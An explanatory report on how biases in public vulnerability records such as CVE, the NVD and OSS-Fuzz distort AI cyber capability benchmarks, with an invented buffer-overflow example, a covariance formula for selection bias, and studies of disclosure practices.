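# How biases in public vulnerability records distort AI cyber capability evaluations

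## From a software flaw to a test of an AI model

An AI cyber capability evaluation measures how well a model can find, reproduce, exploit or repair flaws in software. AI companies, government institutes and buyers of security tools all use these tests. Most tests reuse flaws that people or tools have already found and reported. The test's builder starts from a public vulnerability record (any open entry describing a software flaw), rebuilds the program as it stood before the fix, and sets the model to work on it. The score therefore depends on the model, on which flaws reached the records, and on how accurately the records describe them.

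### One flaw, its fix and an attack

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker read data, change data or stop the system from working. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define it as a weakness that can be exploited, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". A misplaced button is a bug but not a vulnerability.

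Songjar, an invented music player written in C, reads a song's title from a file. The first byte gives the title's length, and the title follows.

```c
void read_title(FILE *f) {
    char title[32];                      /* room for 32 bytes */
    int len = fgetc(f);                  /* length byte from the file, 0 to 255 */
    size_t n = fread(title, 1, len, f);  /* nothing compares len with 32 */
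    show(title, n);
}
```

Whoever makes the file chooses the length. If the length byte is 200 and 200 letters follow, the program writes 168 bytes past the end of the space it set aside. The patch, the code change that removes the flaw, is a single line before the call to `fread`: `if (len > sizeof title) return;`.

The 201-byte file is a proof of concept, which is an input or script that shows that a flaw can be triggered, without necessarily doing harm. An exploit uses the flaw for an attacker's purpose. Near the `title` array, the computer stores the address where the program should continue after `read_title` ends. An attacker who overwrites that address with a chosen value may be able to make Songjar run other instructions. Modern systems make this hard, for example by placing code at random addresses, so a working exploit can take far more effort than causing a crash and may need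 a second flaw.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) makes the same distinction in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw enters the catalogue only if it has a CVE identifier and a clear remedy, and there is reliable evidence that someone used it, or tried to, on a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's proof of concept does not count as evidence.

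A careful reader could spot Songjar's missing check, but automated tools find many flaws of this sort. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on altered inputs and keeps the inputs that make it fail. On its own, it would miss many memory errors, because a program that has written 168 bytes too far may keep running. Developers therefore combine fuzzers with sanitizers, checks compiled into the program that make it stop and report when certain errors occur. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the manual for one widely used sanitizer, lists the errors it detects, including reads and writes outside an array and the use of memory that the program has already released. This sanitizer's checks typically halve the program's speed, and the program exits at the first error.

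Google runs this combination continuously on open-source software through a service called *OSS-Fuzz*. According to Google's page on the service, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025. Fuzzing can also find errors other than memory errors, such as an arithmetic mistake in the encryption library OpenSSL that Google cited in an early post. But fuzzing only finds an error if some check detects it. If Songjar showed one customer another customer's playlists, nothing would crash, and AddressSanitizer would report nothing.

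### How the flaw becomes a record

Suppose a researcher's fuzzer produces the 201-byte file. She writes privately to Songjar's maintainers, and they agree to keep the flaw secret until a fix is ready. The CVE Program does not prescribe a policy for this stage, so practice varies.

Next, somebody requests a CVE. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw a shared identifier, which is also called a CVE. The non-profit MITRE manages the programme and CISA oversees it. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers, each within an agreed scope. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that there were more than 530 CNAs. GitHub, the code-hosting company, is one, and the programme recently gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status for flaws that their models find in certain software.

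The CNA with the most fitting scope, often the software's supplier, gets the first chance to assign the identifier. If a small project like Songjar is not a CNA, its maintainers can turn to MITRE, which acts as a CNA of last resort. The finder can also send MITRE a request if the supplier is unwilling or does not answer. MITRE warns that a request may be delayed if it lacks the problem type, vendor or project, product, version, description or a reference link. It describes a severity score only as helpful.

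The CNA reserves an identifier, here CVE-1900-0001 (the programme sets the prefix "CVE-1900-" aside for examples). The maintainers then release version 2.4 with the patch and publish an advisory. Once the CNA has disclosed the identifier, it has 72 hours to publish the record, though the rules recommend publishing within 24. The record's state then changes from reserved to published. If the CNA later decides that no vulnerability exists, or that the record duplicates another, it can mark the record as rejected.

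The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), typically picks up the new record within an hour. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes what its staff add. They read the references and tag them by kind, search the web for more, choose a flaw type, supply a severity score if none exists, and write a machine-readable statement of the affected products. A second member of staff checks the result. In April, NIST (2026) announced that it would give priority to certain groups of CVEs and leave the rest without these additions for now.

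The flaw type in a record normally comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weaknesses. CWE-79, for example, is cross-site scripting, a way of planting an attacker's script in a web page. Songjar's flaw fits CWE-121, a buffer overflow on the stack, but it also fits the broader CWE-787, an out-of-bounds write. The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, Songjar's flaw scores 7.8 if the scorer believes that a malicious song file could give an attacker full control of the player, and 5.5 if the scorer expects only a crash. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset of CVE records, would class 7.8 as "high" and 5.5 as "medium".

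The finished record might look like this:

| Field | Entry for Songjar | Who fills it in | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Missing length check in song titles allows a buffer overflow | CNA | Yes |
| Affected versions | 2.0 to 2.3 | CNA; NVD staff may add a product statement | The record must name a product that is or may be affected; the fixed version is only recommended |
| Flaw type | CWE-121 | CNA; CISA or NVD staff may add another | A type or cause, yes, though it can wait if the CNA cannot yet determine it; a CWE code is only recommended |
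| Severity | CVSS 7.8 | CNA, CISA or NVD staff | No |
| Link to the fix | The code change in version 2.4 | CNA, as a reference; NVD staff may add and tag links | One public reference, yes; it need not be the fix |

Several organisations can contribute to the same record. In the CVE Program's format, the CNA's section has required fields, while other approved publishers can add their own sections, which have no required fields. CISA is one of these publishers, and in July 2024 NIST began including CISA's CVSS and CWE entries in the NVD (NIST, 2024). The NVD attributes each entry to its contributor (NIST, 2024), so a reader may find two different severity scores for one flaw. The format also has optional fields for the source file and function at fault.

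To protect itself, a company that uses Songjar mainly needs to know which version to install. A test builder needs the exact code before and after the patch and, for many tests, an input that triggers the flaw. The CVE rules don't guarantee that a record will include the code or the input.

Other public records fill some of the gap. GitHub publishes advisories about open-source packages, some of which have no CVE. China and Japan keep national databases, and the European Union has one built around CVE identifiers. The OSS-Fuzz tracker is especially useful to test builders because a fuzzer's report comes with the input that caused the failure. *ARVO* (2026) packages flaws from OSS-Fuzz so that others can rebuild and trigger them. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, builds its tasks directly from OSS-Fuzz data.

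Many tests with "real-world" in their titles therefore draw on fuzzing reports rather than CVE records. The projects and flaws are real, but that does not mean that an attacker ever used the flaws or that anyone judged them serious enough for a CVE.

### What a test asks of a model

A task is one test item, made up of the code, the instructions, and the check that decides success. An automatic check is called a checker. Songjar could supply tasks that test four separate abilities.

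To test whether a model can find an unknown flaw, the builder gives it Songjar's source code without saying where the problem lies. The model has to choose where to look among perhaps thousands of functions and separate real flaws from code that merely looks suspicious. The builder already knows the flaw, and if the advisory or the patch was in the training data, the model may be recalling the answer. This problem, called contamination, can affect any test that draws on public records.

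Reproducing a described flaw is a narrower task. The model receives the code and a statement such as "the title length is not checked", and must construct a file that triggers the overflow. *CyberGym* (2025) mainly tests this ability. A checker can run the file on versions 2.3 and 2.4 and accept it only if 2.3 crashes and 2.4 does not. Because the description removes much of the need to search, a high score is weak evidence that the model could have found the flaw unaided.

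Exploitation tasks require an attack with a specific effect, such as reading a secret that the program should protect. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether agents can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, and CVE-Bench does so for web applications. For Songjar, the model would have to go from crashing the program to controlling it, despite any defences the builder has left on. Which defences are on can greatly change the difficulty.

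In a repair task, the model must write a patch. The checker replays the 201-byte file, but it should also run ordinary tests of the player, because a patch that makes Songjar refuse every song would also stop the overflow. *CyberGym-E2E* says that *ARVO* cannot serve as a benchmark for agents by itself, partly because it lacks such functional tests.

All the tasks above are executable tasks, meaning that something has to run. The other large family of tests uses labelled-code datasets. The model receives a piece of code, often a single function, and classifies it as vulnerable or safe, and the builder compares the answer with a stored label. These tests take little effort because nobody has to compile anything. However, a model that always answers "vulnerable" scores 50% on a set that is half vulnerable and half safe, whereas it cannot produce a working exploit by guessing in this way.

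The labels often come from patches. If a security fix changed a function, the dataset's builder gives the old version a patch-derived label, marking it as vulnerable. Suppose Songjar's developers added the length check and, in the same commit, tidied up the function that draws the volume slider. A simple labelling script would mark both functions as vulnerable. A function taken out of its program may also not contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable. If every caller of `read_title` had already rejected files with long titles, the function would look just as dangerous but be harmless.

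Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, compared executable datasets with code-sample datasets. Of 24 executable datasets, 23 had independently checked labels. Of 41 code-sample datasets, 20 took their flaws from authentic projects or CVEs, and only 3 kept the code in the unit that developers deploy. They note that part of this pattern follows from their definitions, and a run that triggers the flaw does check the label. Even so, it seems right to trust a successful execution more than an untested label. The execution establishes only the behaviour it triggered, in the environment the builder chose.

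### Who relies on the scores

AI companies report cyber test results in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. They use the results to help decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own tests to advise ministers and to give the companies an outside assessment. Buyers want to know which model will find or fix the most flaws in their code.

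According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave trusted partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026, so that they could harden their software, and OpenAI opened a similar programme on 7 May. Benchmark scores are only one input to major access decisions like these, but they are among the few inputs that outsiders can compare across models.

The most harmful error depends on how the test result will be used. A company deciding whether to release a model should worry most about a test that underestimates the model's ability to carry out attacks. For a bank choosing a code reviewer, overestimation is the greater risk, because a high score on C libraries is weak evidence of how well the model will review the bank's Java applications.

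### How the records can mislead

A test score is meant to estimate how well a model would do on some wider set of flaws, called the target population. Even if every task in the test is sound, selection bias arises when the flaws in the test are easier or harder for the model than those in the target population. For example, a hypothetical model that solves 80% of memory errors and 30% of faulty permission checks would score 75% on a test with nine memory errors for every faulty permission check. If only 30% of the flaws that matter to the user are memory errors and the rest are faulty permission checks, the model would solve 45% of them.

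Wrong labels distort the scoring of individual tasks. Suppose that Songjar's record lists only version 2.3 as affected, although the flaw entered the code in version 2.0. A builder who relies on the record might use version 2.2 as an example of safe code, and a model that correctly reports the overflow there would lose a point. If a record instead lists a safe version as affected, a model would gain a point for reporting a flaw that isn't there.

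A builder can leave out records with missing fields, but this changes the sample. If the CNA never linked the fix, the builder may be unable to recover the code from before and after the fix, and Songjar's flaw drops out of the test. Flaws from projects that document their fixes well stay in, and they may differ from the rest in ways that affect the score.

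## Deciding which flaws a score should speak for

A model's test score is its exact success rate on the tasks in that test. The score is biased only when someone uses it to estimate the model's success rate on other flaws. For the hypothetical model described earlier, 75% is correct for software in which nine in ten flaws are memory errors, but wrong for software with a different mix.

A builder therefore has to name the target population before anyone can judge the test. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) makes the same point about datasets in general, which can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another.

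### Four candidate populations

| Target population | A claim that it suits |
|---|---|
| All flaws in deployed software | The model would find half of the flaws in the software that people run |
| Flaws that attackers exploit | The model could have written exploits for half of the flaws that attackers used last year |
| Flaws in one organisation's code | The model would catch half of the flaws in this bank's applications |
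| Flaws in a list of critical projects | The model would find half of the flaws in the 200 open-source projects that hospitals depend on most |

The claim about all deployed software is the hardest to support, because nobody has a list of undiscovered flaws. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) rated AI systems on real software in *SoK*, a review written partly by NIST staff. They graded each system by the share of its results that proved correct, because they did not know which flaws it had missed. Builders who use public records as a stand-in for a full list measure success only on the flaws people have found and disclosed so far. The remaining flaws may be harder to find, if people found the easy ones first, or easier to find, if they sit in software that nobody has examined.

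Flaws that attackers exploit are the natural choice for a company worried about misuse. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied CVEs published since January 2024 and found that attackers exploited only about 1% within two or three months of publication. CISA's KEV catalogue is an obvious starting point, but it excludes exploited flaws that have no CVE or no clear remedy. Mosk added a larger catalogue from the security firm VulnCheck, and the two together show exploitation for 5,718 CVEs. Both catalogues miss attacks that nobody noticed, and both reflect what attackers have found worth the effort until now. If a model makes some exploits take much less effort, attackers may turn to flaws they used to ignore, so a release decision probably needs a wider set of flaws than those exploited last year.

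An organisation that wants a score for its own code can get a better one from its internal bug tracker than from public records, because the tracker also includes flaws that it fixed without telling anyone. Its mix of flaws may also be far from the average. According to Mosk, before the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, memory errors made up 33.0% of the CVEs of the large US firms that later had early access to the model, but 15.5% of those of other firms outside China. The drawback is that one company may have few past flaws to test on. With only 30 usable flaws, its score would have a standard error of about nine points.

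A list of critical projects has the advantage of being public. A benchmark builder can pick projects from it at random and pay experts to search them for flaws, including ones that no public record contains. The experts will still miss some, and any claim about critical projects depends on how well the list identifies them.

Many tests don't name a target population, so readers have to infer one from the rules for including tasks. CVE-Bench draws only on web-related CVEs from the NVD with a CVSS score of at least 9.0, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on self-improving security agents. The paper also lists a reported score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on the first version of CVE-Bench. That score is informative about critical flaws in web applications, but it is weak evidence about medium-severity web flaws and weaker still about flaws in operating systems.

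### How large the bias is

For each flaw in the target population, let R = 1 if the flaw is in the test and 0 if it is not. Let Y = 1 if the model solves the flaw, or would solve it if it were set as a task, and 0 otherwise. E[ ] denotes the average over the whole population, so E[R] is the share of the population that is in the test, and E[Y] is the success rate that the builder wants to know.

The test average is the number of solved flaws in the test divided by the number of flaws in the test, or E[RY] / E[R]. Subtracting the population average gives the bias:

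```
test average − population average = E[RY] / E[R] − E[Y]
                                  = (E[RY] − E[R] E[Y]) / E[R]
                                  = Cov(R, Y) / E[R]
```

Cov(R, Y), the covariance of R and Y, is positive if the test is more likely to include flaws the model can solve than flaws it can't, negative if it is less likely to, and zero if there is no difference. Meng derives this identity for any sample average. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the builder chose the tasks. It requires correct values of Y, so a faulty checker adds a separate error.

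In a hypothetical population of 10,000 flaws, half are memory errors and half are access-control errors, such as faulty permission checks. The test includes 9% of the memory errors and 1% of the access-control errors.

| | Memory errors | Access-control errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the population | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Flaws that the model can solve | 4,000 (80%) | 1,500 (30%) | 5,500 (55%) |
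| Flaws in the test | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Solved flaws in the test | 360 | 15 | 375 (75%) |

Here E[RY] is 375/10,000, or 0.0375. E[R] is 0.05 and E[Y] is 0.55, so their product is 0.0275. The covariance is therefore 0.0375 − 0.0275 = 0.01. Dividing it by E[R] gives 0.20, the 20-point gap between 75% and 55%.

The table assumes that, within each type, the flaws in the test are as hard as those left out. If fuzzers had supplied mainly the shallow memory errors, the score would be further off, and splitting the results into two types would not reveal this.

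The score can also be too low. If the model solved 30% of memory errors and 80% of access-control errors, its true rate would still be 55%, but it would solve only 135 + 40 = 175 of the 500 tasks, or 35%. If it solved 55% of each type, the score would be correct despite the uneven mix. We therefore can't tell whether a score is too high just from knowing that the test contains too many memory errors.

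If easy flaws are more likely to be included, a larger test makes the score look more precise without correcting its bias. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Doubling both inclusion rates gives 1,000 tasks, but the score is still 75%. The usual 95% confidence interval narrows from about 71–79% to about 72–78%, and both intervals exclude the true value.

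Even slight selection can do this damage. In the example, the correlation between R and Y is only 0.09, yet six flaws drawn at random from the population would typically give an estimate about as close to the truth as the 500-task test does. Meng studied the 2016 US presidential election and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people would be only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

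Nobody can calculate the correlation from the test alone, because every flaw in the test has R = 1. If the builder knew nothing about the 9,500 flaws outside the test, the true success rate could lie anywhere from 3.75% to 98.75%. To narrow that range, the builder needs outside information, such as the share of each flaw type in the target population, which can be used to reweight the score.

### When a ranking of models survives

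A buyer may only want to know which of two models is better, not their exact success rates. The same formula covers this case if Y is the difference between the two models' results on each flaw. Any bias that affects both models equally cancels out. If one model is better on every type of flaw, it stays ahead whatever the mix of types, provided that the tasks within each type are typical. If each model is better on some types, the ranking depends on the mix.

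*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the leading model depends on the type of flaw. AI systems attacked the same 209 publicly disclosed memory errors. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on all 20 use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released, while GPT-5.5 succeeded on 17. On the 113 flaws that involve reading outside an array, GPT-5.5 led by 111 to 88. At these success rates, Opus 4.7 would come first in a test of only these two types if use-after-free flaws made up more than about 58% of the tasks. A lead of three flaws out of 20 could easily be chance, and the two models ran inside different agent software, so the example shows how the mix of flaws can change a ranking better than it shows which model is stronger on each type.

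The choice of flaws is most likely to change the ranking of two models when their scores are close. Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.3-Codex by 167 successful attacks to 161 across all 209 flaws, but lost by 88 to 97 when only the out-of-bounds reads were counted.

*SecLens* (Halder, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of flaws and also found that different models led on different types. It tested 12 models on whether they could tell if functions taken from before and after security fixes were vulnerable. In its results table, five different models came first in at least one of eight flaw categories. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Kimi K2.5 on memory safety, by 0.69 to 0.61 on a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms, but lost on access control, by 0.59 to 0.67. Gemini 3 Flash, however, beat Qwen3-Coder in all eight categories, so no weighted average of the category scores could reverse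 their order.

Research on image recognition gives some reason for optimism about rankings. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI testing, reports that when researchers recreated the test sets of two standard image benchmarks, models' accuracy changed but their order did not. It adds that rankings are stable only if the models trained on the same data. Competing AI companies do not share their training data, so it would be unwise to rely on this result for cyber tests.

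### How bias enters the records

R depends on many people's decisions, most of which are made before any test builder sees the flaw. Christey and Martin described these decisions in *Buying Into the Bias* (2013), as maintainers of two vulnerability databases. They were objecting to the use of record counts to compare the security of products, but their four types of bias apply equally to tests built from records.

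They use "selection bias" in a narrower sense than statisticians do. It covers the software a researcher chooses to examine, the methods the researcher uses, and the sources a database's staff have time to monitor. Publication bias concerns how much of what researchers find is made public. One researcher who had published many flaws in industrial control systems began keeping his findings private to give his new business an advantage. Both types of bias change R, and they bias a score if they over-represent flaws that are easy or hard for the model to find.

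Abstraction bias comes from the choice of what to count as one flaw. One database may give ten flaws a single identifier while another gives them ten. If ten products contain the same faulty library and each supplier publishes its own record, a benchmark builder who turned each record into a task would count one success ten times. The total number of flaws in the population also depends on this choice, so the builder must define one flaw before a "true" success rate has any meaning.

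Measurement bias covers mistakes in verifying, describing and rating a flaw. Christey and Martin note that database staff often give vague reports the worst possible severity score. A test with a severity cut-off, such as CVE-Bench, could therefore include minor flaws.

The paper gives examples of the biases but does not estimate how large each one is. In August 2008, for example, a single researcher using a simple search method caused a large spike in reports of symlink flaws, which involve files that point to other files. Software had not suddenly become worse at handling such files, so a test built from that month's records would have reflected one person's interests.

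### A basket of flaws, and who would fill it

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks et al., 2026) proposes that a security benchmark should work like a consumer price index. Statistical offices track prices with a basket of goods that they revise as people's spending changes. A benchmark's builders would keep a representative basket of tasks and update it as organisations patch and upgrade their computers, servers and AI agents. New tasks could come from regular competitions or from software that turns recent CVEs into tasks. The paper suggests combining a stable set of tasks with a changing one to keep results comparable over time.

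Their main concern is that tests go out of date as suppliers fix the flaws and write-ups enter the models' training data. Fresh tasks would help with both problems. A common set of flaws might also make results easier to compare. In *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies and found that the studies drew on the same few public records but defined labels and success too differently for their results to be comparable.

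But updating the basket doesn't necessarily make it representative. Nobody can survey undiscovered flaws the way statistical offices survey what households buy. A basket drawn from the CVE catalogue would reflect changes in reporting as well as in software. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025, and six organisations accounted for two thirds of the increase. The software in use can't have changed nearly that much in a year.

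Revising the basket also changes the score. In the two-type example, going from a 90/10 mix to an even one would lower the result from 75% to 55% with no change in the model. The builder would need to run the same model on the old and new baskets to separate the effect of the revision from that of a change in the model.

Abdelnabi and colleagues do not say who should choose the basket, and the choice can decide the result. Halder and colleagues scored models for five roles, using weights based on job descriptions, industry standards and practitioners' judgement. Qwen3-Coder, which rarely raises false alarms but misses most flaws, got 76 out of 100 for a head of engineering and 45 for a chief information security officer. Those weights apply to measures such as cost and missed flaws, but weights on flaw types can change a model's score in the same way.

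An AI company that chose the mix of flaws to test would have an interest in one that suits its model, or one that makes a dangerous model look weak. A government institute seems a better choice for tests that inform release decisions, but its mix would not suit a bank that wants to check its own Java code. Looking for a single mix is probably a mistake. Test builders could instead publish success rates for each type of flaw, and each user could apply their own mix, ideally one they wrote down before seeing the results.

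## Which flaws get a public record

A flaw gets a CVE only if someone looks at the code, finds the flaw and reports it, the software's owner accepts that it is a security matter, and a CNA assigns a number. Modest differences in the chance of passing each step compound, because a flaw has to pass all five. If a memory error had an 80% chance of passing each step and a faulty permission check had a 60% chance, about 33% of the memory errors would get a CVE, but only about 8% of the faulty permission checks would. Nobody has measured the real chances at every step, but several studies give an idea of how many flaws are lost at some of them.

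### Looking for flaws and finding them

People look for flaws where they have access and a reason to search. Few outsiders can read a bank's private code. Open-source code is available to everyone, but finding flaws in it often pays poorly. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2025) studied bug bounty platforms, which handle reports of flaws and often arrange rewards for them. In a random sample of 1,000 reports on open-source projects, the finder earned about $55 on average. The paper reports an average of $1,000 on HackerOne, a large platform. Someone who hunts for flaws for a living therefore has good reason to look at well-funded companies' products instead.

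Fuzzers also depend on people to prepare them. Syzbot, a service that continuously fuzzes operating-system kernels, relies on descriptions of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. *SyzRetrospector* (2024) surveyed 30 recent kernel CVEs and concluded that Syzbot could not have found 13 of them. In seven of those cases, the reason was that nobody had written the right descriptions.

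A tool that reaches the right code may still miss the flaw. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) tested fuzzers and static analysers, which examine code without running it, on 112 known CVEs in C and C++ programs. Fuzzers alone found 33 of the flaws, static analysers alone found 30, both found 10, and neither found 39. The fuzzers tended to find the same flaws as each other, so running more of them would not make the records much more varied. The 39 missed flaws have CVEs because someone found them another way, and the study cannot show how many similar flaws remain undiscovered.

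### Reasons to report a flaw or keep quiet

Attackers usually keep the flaws they find secret, but academic researchers have an incentive to publicize theirs, because a list of CVEs makes a new tool look useful. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) reviewed 150 papers, 59 of which claimed 662 CVEs in total. The reviewers checked 339 of these and found that developers had fixed or at least acknowledged only 43%. Developers had ignored another 20%, including 14 flaws in projects that had been abandoned for years or had almost no users. Researchers seeking credit evidently report some flaws that few attackers would bother with, and these enter the public records.

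Abandoned projects also pose a problem for finders who don't want credit, since nobody is there to receive the report. Under the CVE Program, CNAs should still assign CVEs to flaws in unsupported products, whether or not a fix exists. But finders have to request a CVE without the maintainers' help, and many probably give up.

A supplier whose own staff find a flaw can fix it without telling anyone. The CVE Program recommends disclosure and a CVE if the flaw could cause significant harm or if other parties need to act, but it does not require either. Suppliers can also attach conditions to reports from outsiders, such as a ban on disclosure. Since August 2026, a CNA has had to offer a way to request a CVE without conditions that would interfere with assigning and publishing it, or lose its right to the first chance to assign. The programme does not apply rule changes to existing records, so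 older CVEs still reflect the older rules.

### The owner's decision

The owner may not consider the reported problem a security issue, sometimes with good reason. According to the fuzzing review, developers tended to ignore memory leaks in programs such as assemblers, which run briefly and are not exposed to outside attackers.

In other cases the owner accepts the report and fixes the flaw, but nobody requests a CVE. Ayala and colleagues found no CVE for 2,386 of 4,033 bug bounty reports (59%) and for 378 of 3,798 GitHub advisories (10%). The GitHub figure is low partly because GitHub imports many of its advisories from the NVD, where they already have CVEs. The bug bounty figure covers only reports that the platforms had made public, so the rate among all reports could be quite different.

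The researchers then read 250 of the bounty reports without a CVE. In 70% of them, the maintainer gave no reason for not requesting one. In another 20%, the maintainer said that a fix was in place or made the attack impossible. This is a poor reason, because people still running the old version remain at risk. Only 10% of the reports described the flaw as little threat. On huntr, one of the two platforms, a finder needs the maintainer's permission to get a CVE unless the project is among the 40% most popular. Maintainers of less popular projects can therefore keep flaws out of the records more easily.

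Paperwork and fear of publicity may explain some of this reluctance. Ayala and colleagues asked maintainers why flaws with CVEs took longer to resolve. Of the 49 who replied, 17 cited the formal process and 16 cited public scrutiny or a lack of resources.

A proof of concept seems to help a flaw get a CVE. Of 250 advisories with CVEs, 47% contained a proof of concept, compared with only 8% of the 172 advisories that the researchers identified as lacking a CVE for no good reason. More serious flaws may attract both a proof of concept and a CVE, so the comparison does not prove that one leads to the other. If proofs of concept do help, CVE records over-represent flaws that are easy to demonstrate. Such flaws may also be easier for a model to reproduce, which would inflate its score.

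### Silent fixes

A silent fix removes a flaw without publicly linking the code change to a security problem. This is often deliberate and responsible. *Fixseeker* (2025) explains that guidelines for coordinated disclosure recommend that developers leave security out of the message attached to a code change. Attackers also read public code, so silence gives users time to update. The flaw stays out of the public records only if nobody publishes it later.

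Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, traced the fixes for 832 CVEs in Maven, a large collection of Java packages. Developers made 361 of the fixes (43.4%) silently, with no link to a public report, discussion or other information about the flaw. Only 51 of the 257 code repositories had both silent and open fixes, but those 51 accounted for 59% of the CVEs.

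*Learning to Catch Security Patches* (2020), an earlier study that used a different definition, searched the messages of known security patches for security-related terms. It found no such terms in 15% of Wireshark's patches, 37% of Linux's and 99% of OpenSSL's. An evaluation builder who collects flaws by searching patch messages for these terms would find most of Wireshark's flaws and almost none of OpenSSL's.

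Neither study measured how many silently fixed flaws never get a record. Every flaw in the Maven study eventually received a CVE, so 43.4% is not the share that silent fixing hides. There is some evidence that hidden flaws exist, as *Open or Sneaky?* (2021) reports that flaws without a CVE are not uncommon in databases of open-source vulnerabilities. These flaws appear in release notes less often than flaws with a CVE. They also take longer to reach the databases, probably in part because researchers and toolmakers discover some of them only by scanning packages for unreported fixes. These scans miss an unknown number of silent fixes.

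### What the assignment rules leave out

A CNA should assign a CVE if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is or will be public, and the product is within its scope. A supplier that is a CNA cannot block a CVE on its own if the flaw is already public. If it refuses or does not reply within 72 hours, an organisation higher up in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to assign the number. The programme's podcast, We Speak CVE, described this "right of refusal" as new in the 2024 rules. A finder who has kept the flaw secret is in a weaker position, because they have to go through a dispute process if the supplier denies that a vulnerability exists.

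Private code is almost entirely absent from CVE records. CNAs should not assign CVEs to flaws in products that were never publicly available, so a bank's in-house payment system could have hundreds of known flaws and no CVEs.

Flaws in hosted services, such as webmail, are probably badly under-represented in public records, but outsiders can't check this because they have no list of the flaws that companies fix internally. A CNA is not allowed to refuse a CVE merely because the product runs in the cloud or uses AI, and the record format has a tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services. However, the company that runs a service can usually fix a flaw for all its customers at once. Nobody else then needs to act, which removes one of the main reasons for disclosure.

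Some flaws get a CVE number but no published record. Ayala and colleagues asked MITRE about 47 CVEs that were missing from the NVD, and MITRE attributed 27 of the gaps to delays by the responsible CNA. One of the 47 was a critical flaw in dompdf, which converts web pages to PDF files. The flaw had been public since October 2021, but two years later its CVE was still only reserved. Such gaps appear to be fairly rare. *Never Emitted* (2026) found that six CVEs cited in published GitHub advisories, or 1.9% of its sample, had no record at the CVE service.

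### How many flaws make one record

CVE Program rules also determine whether related flaws share a number. The main test is whether developers could fix one flaw without fixing the other.

| Situation | CVEs under the current rules |
|---|---|
| Songjar has one overflow in its title reader and another in its playlist reader, each with its own fix | Two (recommended) |
| The CNA is unsure whether the two flaws can be fixed separately | One (recommended) |
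| Another music player contains Songjar's faulty code | One for both players (compulsory) |
| Another player has the same kind of mistake in code of its own | One for each player (recommended) |
| The CNA is unsure whether the players share the faulty code | One for each player (recommended) |

CNAs can reasonably reach different answers. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) reports that many NVD entries list several security patches for one CVE. In the Maven study, 23.9% of CVEs had a fix spread over more than one code change. This figure doesn't measure how many records merge separate flaws, because a single flaw can be fixed through several changes.

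*The Sound of Silence* (2020) cites the Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who argued that only a small fraction of the kernel's security fixes had CVEs. In February 2024 Linux became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), which allows its developers to assign CVEs themselves. They have since assigned CVEs to thousands of bug fixes.

Under the current policy, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, the kernel's CVE team assigns a CVE to any bug fix that it identifies as a potential security issue. The team calls itself "overly cautious" because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and this is often not evident when developers fix it. It normally assigns the number only after the fix has reached a stable version, and it assigns none for flaws in versions that are no longer supported. Weiner (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*,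 writes that the definition of a kernel CVE has expanded beyond security.

A kernel bug that received a CVE in 2020 had usually been judged to deserve one, but a kernel CVE from 2025 may describe a bug that nobody has shown to be exploitable. If a benchmark builder turned recent kernel CVEs into exploitation tasks, some tasks might have no solution, and a low score would partly reflect the policy for assigning CVEs.

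Numbering policies can also cause the abstraction bias that Christey and Martin described. Suppose two projects each fix 50 flaws. One gives every flaw its own CVE and publishes 50 records, while the other puts five flaws in each record and publishes 10. A model solves 40% of the first project's flaws and 70% of the second's, or 55% overall. If the builder makes one task from each record, the model's expected score is (50 × 40% + 10 × 70%) / 60 = 45%, which is ten points too low.

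### How often fuzzer-found flaws get CVEs

Very few bugs found by fuzzers get a CVE. For *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, Ding and Le Goues (2021) collected 23,907 reports from 316 projects, dated May 2016 to October 2020. They searched CVE records for links to these reports and found them for 98, or 0.4%. Of those 98 bugs, 80 were dangerous memory reads or writes.

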